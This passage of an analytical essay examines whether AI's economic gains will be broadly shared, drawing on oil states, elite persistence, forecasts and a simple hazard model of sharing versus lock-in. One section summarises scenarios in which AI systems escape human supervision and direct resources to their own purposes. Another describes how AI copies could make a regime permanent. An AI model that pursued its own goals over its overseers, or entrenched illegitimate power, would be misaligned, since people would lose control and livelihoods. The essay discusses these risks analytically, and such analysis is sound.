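The finding also concerns dictatorships that survived rather than democracies that collapsed. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, for example, had a stable democracy and an honest civil service long before its first big find. The United States and most of Europe therefore start from a better position than the oil evidence alone would suggest.

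AI could still be a stronger curse than oil. Oil runs out, so rulers who depend on it have some reason to develop other industries and the people who work in them. And even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and officials.

### Why some oil rulers shared

Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler throughout. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money.

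*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) attributes the difference to the kind of opposition each ruler faced. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman had an organised, popular movement that wanted to take over the central government. The sultan could weaken it by building schools and clinics, and he had enough oil money to do so without giving up much. Repression alone would have been risky, because soldiers might have changed sides. Separatist movements don't have the same effect, because a region that wants independence is hard to win over with better schools.

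Eibl and Hertog then tested this on countries around the world. In the 15 years after such a movement appeared, secondary school enrolment in oil-rich countries was 15 percentage points higher than in oil-rich countries without one. In countries without oil, rulers who faced the same threat had less money to spend, and there was no clear improvement.

This is fairly bad news for people living under a dictatorship with advanced AI. Oman's rulers shared because they feared an uprising, and automated policing could remove that fear. Drago and Laine also expect rulers to take such benefits back once they feel safe. Eibl and Hertog are more optimistic, because cutting a popular programme gives opponents something to rally around, but that also depends on opponents being able to organise.

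Oil has been less harmful to living standards than to democracy. Eibl and Hertog point out that many studies compare oil states with other countries of the same income. Oil has raised the oil states' income, so this comparison makes them look worse than they should. A few studies that avoid this problem find that natural resources improve health and education on average. The oil record suggests that people without leverage may wait a very long time for a say in government, even if they get some of the money.

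### How long power and fortunes have lasted

Most dictatorships have been short-lived. *The Digital Dictators* (Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, 2020) reports that the typical one lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and has lasted nearly 25 years since. It suggests that digital surveillance and censorship are part of the reason. A few have lasted much longer. The Communists ruled Russia for 74 years, and the Kim family has run North Korea since 1948.

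Family advantages can outlast governments. In *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, Barone and Mocetti (2021) compared a detailed 1427 tax survey of Florence with the city's 2011 tax records, using surnames to connect people with their likely ancestors. They estimated an earnings elasticity of about 0.04, which means that if one family earned twice as much as another in 1427, its descendants earned about 3% more in 2011. Descendants of a family at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earned 5% more than descendants of one at the 10th. The same comparison for property gives a difference of 12%.

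Any earnings difference after almost six centuries is remarkable, but 5% is small. If the advantage faded at a steady rate, it halved about every 125 years. Barone and Mocetti find that children in the fifteenth century were much more likely than children today to end up in their parents' position, so the advantage probably faded more slowly at first. Surnames are an imperfect guide to ancestry, which could make the estimate too low, and the data exclude families that left Florence.

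The American South shows how quickly a rich group can recover after losing much of its property. In 1860, enslaved people accounted for about half of Southern wealth. Emancipation ended that form of wealth, and only slaveholders in Washington, D.C., were compensated. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compares white Southern families that had been equally rich before the war. Those that had owned more slaves lost more, but their sons had almost caught up by 1900 and their grandsons completely by 1940.

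An earlier version of the study, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson's *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (2019), gives more detail on the losses and the recovery. Between 1860 and 1870, wealth fell by 38% for the median white Southern household and by 75% for one at the 90th percentile. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families that had lost less, and these connections helped them enter business and office work. Most former slaveholders had also kept their land, and new laws made it harder for freed people to leave an employer.

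The recovery was only relative to other white Southerners. Compared with Northerners who had been equally rich, about a quarter of the loss remained among the sons in 1900, and about a tenth among the grandsons in 1940. Even so, this is good evidence that an elite that loses one kind of asset may soon regain its position if it keeps its land, connections and influence over the law. A law that took half of the stock of every AI company would leave the owners with the other half and their connections.

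### How AI could make a regime permanent

Lock-in means a distribution of power or wealth so stable that ordinary political and economic change no longer undoes it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove among the ways AI could permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI as capable as people would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for at least millions of years. They reach this figure by asking what has ended institutions in the past and whether AI could prevent it.

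One cause is succession, since rulers die and their successors often want something else. Mikhail Gorbachev rose through the Soviet Communist Party and then began the reforms that led to its fall. An AI system doesn't age, so it could keep following its founder's instructions after the founder dies.

A regime could also guard against defection by staffing its police and army with copies of one thoroughly tested AI system and regularly comparing each copy with the original. It would no longer have to worry that a general might join the protesters.

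A regime's goals could also change over time as each generation of officials misremembers or reinterprets them. Computers can prevent much of this by keeping several copies of a file and correcting any copy that differs from the majority. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of damage before the next check, the chance that at least two are damaged is 0.03%, and more copies would lower it further. The regime could also preserve the original AI and ask it what the goals mean in new situations, which copies of the text alone would not settle.

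The effect on a regime's lifetime could be large, because small yearly risks add up.

| Yearly chance that the regime ends | Average lifetime | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 0.003% |
| 4% | 25 years | 2% |
| 1% | 100 years | 37% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% |

The first two rows correspond roughly to the typical dictatorship before and after 2000. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regime's 4% annual risk of falling consists of 3% from succession, defection and error and 1% from foreign enemies. If AI removed the 3%, the regime would last 100 years on average instead of 25. To last much longer than that, it would have to reduce the risk from foreign enemies too.

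Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore assume, in their strongest case, that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. They also assume that people can build AI that reliably pursues the goals it is given. Both conditions are demanding, and current methods of controlling AI fall well short of the second.

Lock-in could also preserve a generous arrangement. If everyone held an equal stake in the assets when the rules became fixed, nobody would have to fear a later government taking their stake away. So the distribution of assets at that moment could matter more than at any other time in history.

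### Rivalry among owners and states

Owners who compete with one another might still need the public. Carvalho cites the economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, whose explanation for Britain's wider franchise doesn't depend on fear of revolution. When few people could vote, politicians could win by doing favours for a handful of people. Much of the elite was left out of these favours and preferred a larger electorate, because politicians would then have to offer things that benefited everyone, such as clean water. AI owners might similarly want courts and regulators that no single rival controlled. But they may have less use for shared services if their own machines can provide everything.

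Competition would also make it harder for one company to dominate. Carvalho considers a future in which advanced AI is cheap to develop and run. The leading companies then couldn't threaten to cut off a country's access, because the country could run its own systems. Open-weight models lag only a short time behind the leading ones, which makes this future more plausible. But workers would not regain their leverage, because a cheap AI from a small company could replace them as easily as an expensive one from a large company.

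Rivalry between states could prevent lock-in, but it could also discourage sharing. Drago and Laine warn that a country which taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income might fall behind others. Suppose two countries have equal stocks of AI capital that grow at the same rate, and one gives its people even 1% of its stock every year while the other gives nothing. After 50 years, the country that shares has about 40% less capital than its rival. It would be in danger if the rival turned that lead into weapons, so countries might have to agree to share at the same time.

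### Generosity when it costs little

Owners might share because they could easily afford to. Giving every American $50,000 a year would cost about $17 trillion, or about half of today's national output. In an economy 100 times as large, it would cost about 0.5% of output. Americans already give around 2% of national output to charity each year, though much of it goes to churches, universities and other causes that don't mainly help the poor.

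This is probably the best reason to doubt that people without leverage would be left with nothing. Only some of the owners would have to be generous, and the evidence from oil-rich states suggests that even autocrats sometimes spend a good deal on their people.

But generosity may become cheap too late to help many people. An economy that grows 10% a year takes 48 years to become 100 times as large, and one that grows 30% a year takes about 18. People could lose their wages long before then. They would also depend on the continued goodwill of donors they couldn't vote out. Drago and Laine think it is reasonable to worry about any arrangement that leaves people without power, even a comfortable one.

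### Machines that don't obey

Everything above assumes that AI does what its owners want. If it doesn't, owners can't use it to secure their position, which might protect the public. In its published constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Automation removes people who could refuse such orders, and models that refuse could partly restore that check. But a government or company that controlled the training could try to train a model that would comply.

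Disobedience could also leave everyone worse off. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owners would stay in charge, because AI systems would make decisions too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise. In their milder scenario, people remain well off while AI systems direct a growing share of the economy towards their own purposes. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can no longer afford the basics, and the former owners are left waiting for a share of the gains like everyone else.

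## Published estimates of the delay, and what produces them

Published estimates of the delay range from about ten years to forever. Most of the short ones come from remarks by technology executives in interviews, while the fifty- and hundred-year figures are based on interpretations of the Industrial Revolution. The range is wide partly because people are estimating the time until different events, such as the end of scarcity, a rise in wages or a new tax.

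### Ten to fifteen years

Elon Musk gives the shortest estimate. In July 2026 he told The Economist that by 2036 AI and robots would produce so much that money would no longer matter (Lichtenberg 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). The reasoning is that people want money only for what it buys. But somebody would own the robots, and Musk didn't explain in that remark why the owners would give the goods away. The investor Vinod Khosla accepted the prediction, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance", and most of the difficulty is in meeting that condition.

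Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google's experimental lab Google X, expects 12 to 15 bad years starting in 2027, according to Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027*. That would put the end between 2039 and 2042. This too is a remark from a podcast, but Gawdat explains his reasoning in another interview, Digital Disruption's *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity*. He argues that companies and countries race to build AI because each fears losing its position to a rival. Once one of them uses a better system, the others have to follow or become irrelevant, and eventually generals and executives hand their decisions over to AI entirely. Gawdat thinks this will save people, because a very intelligent system would avoid waste and conflict. If a general ordered an AI army to kill a million people, the AI would settle the matter with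 the other side's AI instead.

In Gawdat's account, the wait ends when AI takes over, with no need for higher wages or new taxes. The weakest step is the belief that very capable AI will be kind, because an AI could avoid waste and still work only for its owner. The dates are also imprecise. Gawdat puts the handover five to seven years away, or 12 at most, and in the same interview describes the bad period as already under way. Gawdat also says that nobody knows the future and people could make the bad period shorter, so the estimate is more useful as a warning than as a forecast.

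Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, also expects a painful transition, and told Fortune (2025), "I worry that we fumble it in bad ways." In *AI for All Americans*, Hoffman (2026) argues that choices made in the next 36 months will determine the winners and losers. He reasons that if companies and governments can negotiate how fast AI may safely advance, they can also negotiate how ordinary people will benefit. The 36 months cover only the decisions, so the wait afterwards could be almost any length.

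The heads of the AI companies have mostly estimated when economic disruption would start. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. His estimate does not cover how long the unemployed would wait for a share of the gains.

### Fifty years, or a hundred

The fifty-year figure comes from dating Engels' pause from about 1790 to 1840. A blog post, *The New Engels' Pause*, uses these dates but argues that an AI pause might never end.

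The MIT economist Simon Johnson gives a figure twice as long. In an interview about *Power and Progress*, his book with Daron Acemoglu, he said workers faced "a 100-year struggle" to get any part of the gains from textiles and railways (Dizikes, 2023, *New book asks whether the benefits of AI will be shared widely*). In *Live Long and Prosper*, a review of the book, Loungani (2023) repeats that the new machines did not raise workers' incomes for almost a hundred years, then reports that British wages grew faster than productivity from 1840.

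If wages took off in 1840, a century of stagnation would have to start in about 1740, well before Watt's engine. So the two figures may differ mainly in their starting dates. Johnson may also have been counting to a later date, when workers had unions and votes. But the claim that workers gained nothing for a hundred years fits poorly with Johnson's later paper with Acemoglu, which has real wages growing steadily from the 1830s, and with the lag of about 30 years that Crafts found.

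Johnson was describing the past and did not predict that AI would bring another hundred-year struggle. In the same interview, Johnson said there was still time to choose machines that make workers more useful. The main weakness of these figures as forecasts is that they all come from one country, where output grew slowly and machines could do only some of the work.

### No end without a tax

Trammell and Patel give the most pessimistic answer and the most complete argument. Barring a great shock, they expect inequality under full automation to keep growing until governments tax capital heavily. They give no dates, so their argument doesn't establish when the wait would start.

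Their "never" applies only to the gap between people, and someone on the poorer side of that gap could still get richer every year. Trammell and Patel also suggest other policies that could slow or stop the divergence. Governments could require the very rich to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, much as American law already requires of foundations. They could tax large inheritances and add to small ones, or make it easier for small savers to invest in fast-growing companies.

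*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by the economist Anton Korinek with a similar result. In it, output could grow by more than 18% a year, doubling about every four years, while wages collapse unless governments redistribute. In both arguments, how long people wait for a policy depends on politics, while economics determines what happens without one.

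### A forecasting panel's view of 2050

Karger and colleagues also ran the most careful recent survey on these questions. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete the survey. They weren't asked to estimate the delay, but their answers about wealth give some idea of it.

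The panel considered three levels of AI progress by 2030, including a "rapid" one in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. In that case, the median economist expected the richest tenth of American households to own 80% of all wealth by 2050. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* puts their current share at about 71.2% and reports that every group of experts expected AI to concentrate wealth further. So if sharing means spreading ownership more widely, these economists expected people still to be waiting for it 20 years after the technology arrived.

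They would not necessarily be poor. The economists expected annual growth of about 3.5% in this case. If total wealth grew at that rate until 2050, the richest tenth would have about 2.6 times as much as now and everyone else about 1.6 times as much. But the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55%. The economists attributed about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

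These are medians of personal judgements, and few of the economists gave much thought to a world without work. On policy, 71.8% of the economists supported retraining workers for an AI economy, but only 37.4% supported a universal basic income. The general public was more willing to support both policies. Retraining would do little for people if machines could also do the jobs they retrained for.

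### How far AI forecasts have missed

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a writer on AI, checked 18 months of forecasts. AI experts underestimated progress, and superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. Only AI company leaders were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

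| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

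The last forecast, from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, came less than two years before the event and was wrong by 28 years.

Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI found that the median prediction for the end of 2025 was close to the actual result on most tests. On FrontierMath, forecasters expected 40% and the best score was 40.7%. Their worst miss was on a test of hacking skill, where they expected 62% and AI scored 82%.

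Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. The early arrival of AI therefore doesn't mean that shared prosperity will also come early. If AI can do most work by 2030 instead of 2045, and a law that shares the income passes in 2050 either way, the wait grows from five years to 20.

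Todd's results also suggest that the panel gave too little weight to rapid progress, which economists gave a 14.0% chance and superforecasters 12.6%. But Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they disagreed about when it would arrive. Nobody yet has a track record of forecasting those economic effects.

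### Whether AI shortens the historical lags

Many people in the industry expect change to come faster this time. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *This revolution is happening in years, not decades* that Verizon's chief executive, Dan Schulman, foresees a century of progress within a decade. Hoffman told an audience at Knowledge at Wharton that the change would be faster than any other in history.

There is good evidence for part of the case for a shorter delay. AI reached more than a billion users in under three years, and the American government showed in 2020 that it could pay most households within weeks. Faster growth would also shorten any delay that depends on how much an economy has changed. On Crafts's figures, British output per worker rose by 39% between 1780 and 1840. At 10% growth a year, the same rise would take about three and a half years.

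Governments could also use AI to draft a tax law, estimate its effects and look for loopholes. This might help small countries most, because they can't afford many tax lawyers. But drafting was seldom the main obstacle, and companies could use the same AI to find new loopholes or prepare lawsuits.

Trammell and Patel give two better reasons why redistribution might become easier, as long as democracy lasts. When machines do the work, governments no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage effort. Voters also tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages, so they may be more willing to tax it.

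Elections, however, don't come sooner because technology improves. Only two American presidential elections, in 2028 and 2032, fall before 2036, Musk's target year. Courts need time to hear both sides, and a treaty takes as long as its slowest important member. These delays also matter more when growth is fast, since an economy growing 30% a year nearly triples during one presidential term.

Britain's old-age pensions show how much this limits the effect of faster technology. The table divides the 139 years from Watt's patent to the pensions into the periods before and after steam noticeably raised national productivity, and shows what would happen if each period went faster.

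| Change | Years before productivity rises | Years from then to pensions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's actual history | 61 | 78 | 139 |
| Technology ten times as fast | 6 | 78 | 84 |
| Technology ten times as fast, politics twice as fast | 6 | 39 | 45 |
| Both ten times as fast | 6 | 8 | 14 |

Only the last row gives a wait as short as Gawdat's. Britain is a slow example because it had to create its democracy and tax offices along the way. Still, politics would have to speed up about as much as technology for sharing that took a century to happen in a decade.

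Rapid adoption of AI can also lengthen the delay. The asset manager PIMCO warns that if AI spreads very quickly, workers may lose their jobs before new ones at similar pay appear, as happened to the handloom weavers.

Trammell and Patel add that fast growth makes capital harder to tax. Suppose an investor owns the same amount in two countries and, when one raises its tax, puts all new profits into the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after around a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes less than a year. A country that attracted enough capital could outgrow the others and ignore their threats of sanctions. AI might help governments monitor a tax agreement and punish cheating, but Trammell and Patel call this hope tenuous.

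The economic delays will therefore probably shrink a lot, and the political ones much less. A sudden crisis could still speed up politics, as the pandemic did, especially if many voters lost their jobs at once.

### A model with two rates

A simple model helps to compare the estimates. Suppose that each year there is a fixed chance, *h*, that a country starts sharing the gains broadly if it hasn't already. The chance that people are still waiting after *t* years is then

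$$e^{-ht}$$

The median wait is about 0.69/*h* years, where *h* is the annual rate. That is about 14 years at a rate of 5% and 69 years at 1%. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI.

The next table treats each published length as a median and works out the rate that would produce it.

| Estimate | Start | End | Length | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 2026 | Money stops mattering | 10 years | 6.9% |
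| Gawdat | 2027 | AI takes over decisions | 12–15 years | 4.6%–5.8% |
| Engels' pause, long version | 1790 | Real wages take off | 50 years | 1.4% |
| Johnson | Early industrialisation | Workers get a share | 100 years | 0.7% |
| Trammell and Patel, without policy | Full automation | None | Forever | 0% |

Apart from "forever", the competing estimates correspond to yearly rates of about 0.7% to 7%. Hoffman's 36 months would require a rate of 23%, which would give a country an even chance of settling on broad sharing within that time.

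A second rate, *q*, is the yearly chance of lock-in. If lock-in happens before sharing does, sharing never comes. The chance that it ever comes is

$$\frac{h}{h+q}$$

| Sharing rate | Lock-in rate | Chance that sharing ever comes | Years until the chance that it has come reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 91% | 7 |
| 5% | 1% | 83% | 15 |
| 2% | 1% | 67% | 46 |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | Never quite reaches it |
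| 0.5% | 1% | 33% | Never |

When lock-in is possible, a slow reform may never happen. With a sharing rate of 5%, a 1% risk of lock-in adds only about a year to the figure in the last column. With a sharing rate of 2%, it adds 11 years. With a rate of 1%, there is no date by which sharing is more likely than not to have happened.

### How media control and early ownership change the rates

Media owners can lower *h* by moving a few votes. Suppose a serious proposal to share the gains has 48% support, as a basic income did in the 2017 poll, and comes to a vote every five years on average. If results typically differ from the polls by three percentage points, the proposal passes about one time in four, so *h* is about 5%. The table shows what happens if AI owners use their media to reduce support for the proposal, with a lock-in rate of 1%.

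| Support lost | Chance of passing each vote | Sharing rate | Median wait without lock-in | Chance that sharing ever comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5.0% | 14 years | 83% |
| 1 point | 16% | 3.2% | 22 years | 76% |
| 4 points | 2% | 0.5% | About 150 years | 31% |

Eight weeks of secret arguments by a chatbot had an effect of about one point, too small to distinguish from zero. The estimated effect of Fox News on George W. Bush's vote in 2004 was nearly four points. A small amount of persuasion can therefore add decades when the vote is close, but would make little difference to a proposal with 65% support. The example also assumes that reformers never adapt and that no other media push the opposite way, so the last row is probably too pessimistic.

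Early reform of ownership can instead make broad sharing more likely. Once a country has a public fund or an account for every citizen, a later government can enlarge people's stake by changing a percentage, and the people who already receive payments have a reason to vote for it. If this raised *h* from 5% to 10% and halved the risk of lock-in to 0.5%, the chance of broad sharing would rise from 83% to 95%. Politicians can also cut the payments, as Alaska's shrinking dividend shows, but the model leaves this out because it treats sharing as permanent once it starts.

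Timing matters most if people are about to lose their bargaining power. Suppose *h* is 5% for the next ten years, with no risk of lock-in, and both rates are 1% from then on. The chance that sharing ever comes is then 70%. Doubling *h* for only the first ten years raises that chance to 82%, while doubling *h* for all later years instead raises it to 80%. Greater effort over the next ten years would therefore achieve slightly more than the same effort in all the years after, which supports Hoffman's urgency even if 36 months is too precise.

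### What history could say about the rates

The simplest way to estimate *h* is to divide one by the length of a past wait. Britain waited 78 years from the first noticeable gains from steam to state pensions, which gives 1.3% a year. Counting from 1867, when workers became a majority of voters in the towns, gives 2.4%. Alaska waited 14 years from the discovery of oil to the first dividend, which gives 7%.

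However, one case gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. Britain's 78-year wait is compatible with any rate from 0.03%, at which about one country in 40 would wait 78 years or less, to 4.7%, at which about one in 40 would wait at least that long. The median wait could therefore be anywhere from 15 years to more than 2,000. Twenty such reforms would narrow the range for the rate to between about 0.6 and 1.5 times the estimate, if the cases were independent and comparable.

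Researchers would also have to include the countries where reform never came. With both rates at 1%, half of all countries would never share the gains, and the median wait among the rest would be only 35 years. A historian who studied only the countries that succeeded would therefore underestimate the wait.

The rate has also varied over time. Taxes on the rich rose mostly during the world wars, so *h* may be close to zero in ordinary years and very high in a few terrible ones. Scheve and Stasavage found no tendency for top tax rates to rise after inequality did, which does not support letting *h* rise with inequality.

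The lock-in rate is harder still to estimate, because no regime is known to have become permanent. If 60 countries had gone 150 years without a case, that would be 9,000 country-years, and a common statistical rule would put *q* below about 0.03% a year. But no ruler in that record had AI that could replace soldiers and officials, so the figure is weak evidence about the rate for rulers who do.
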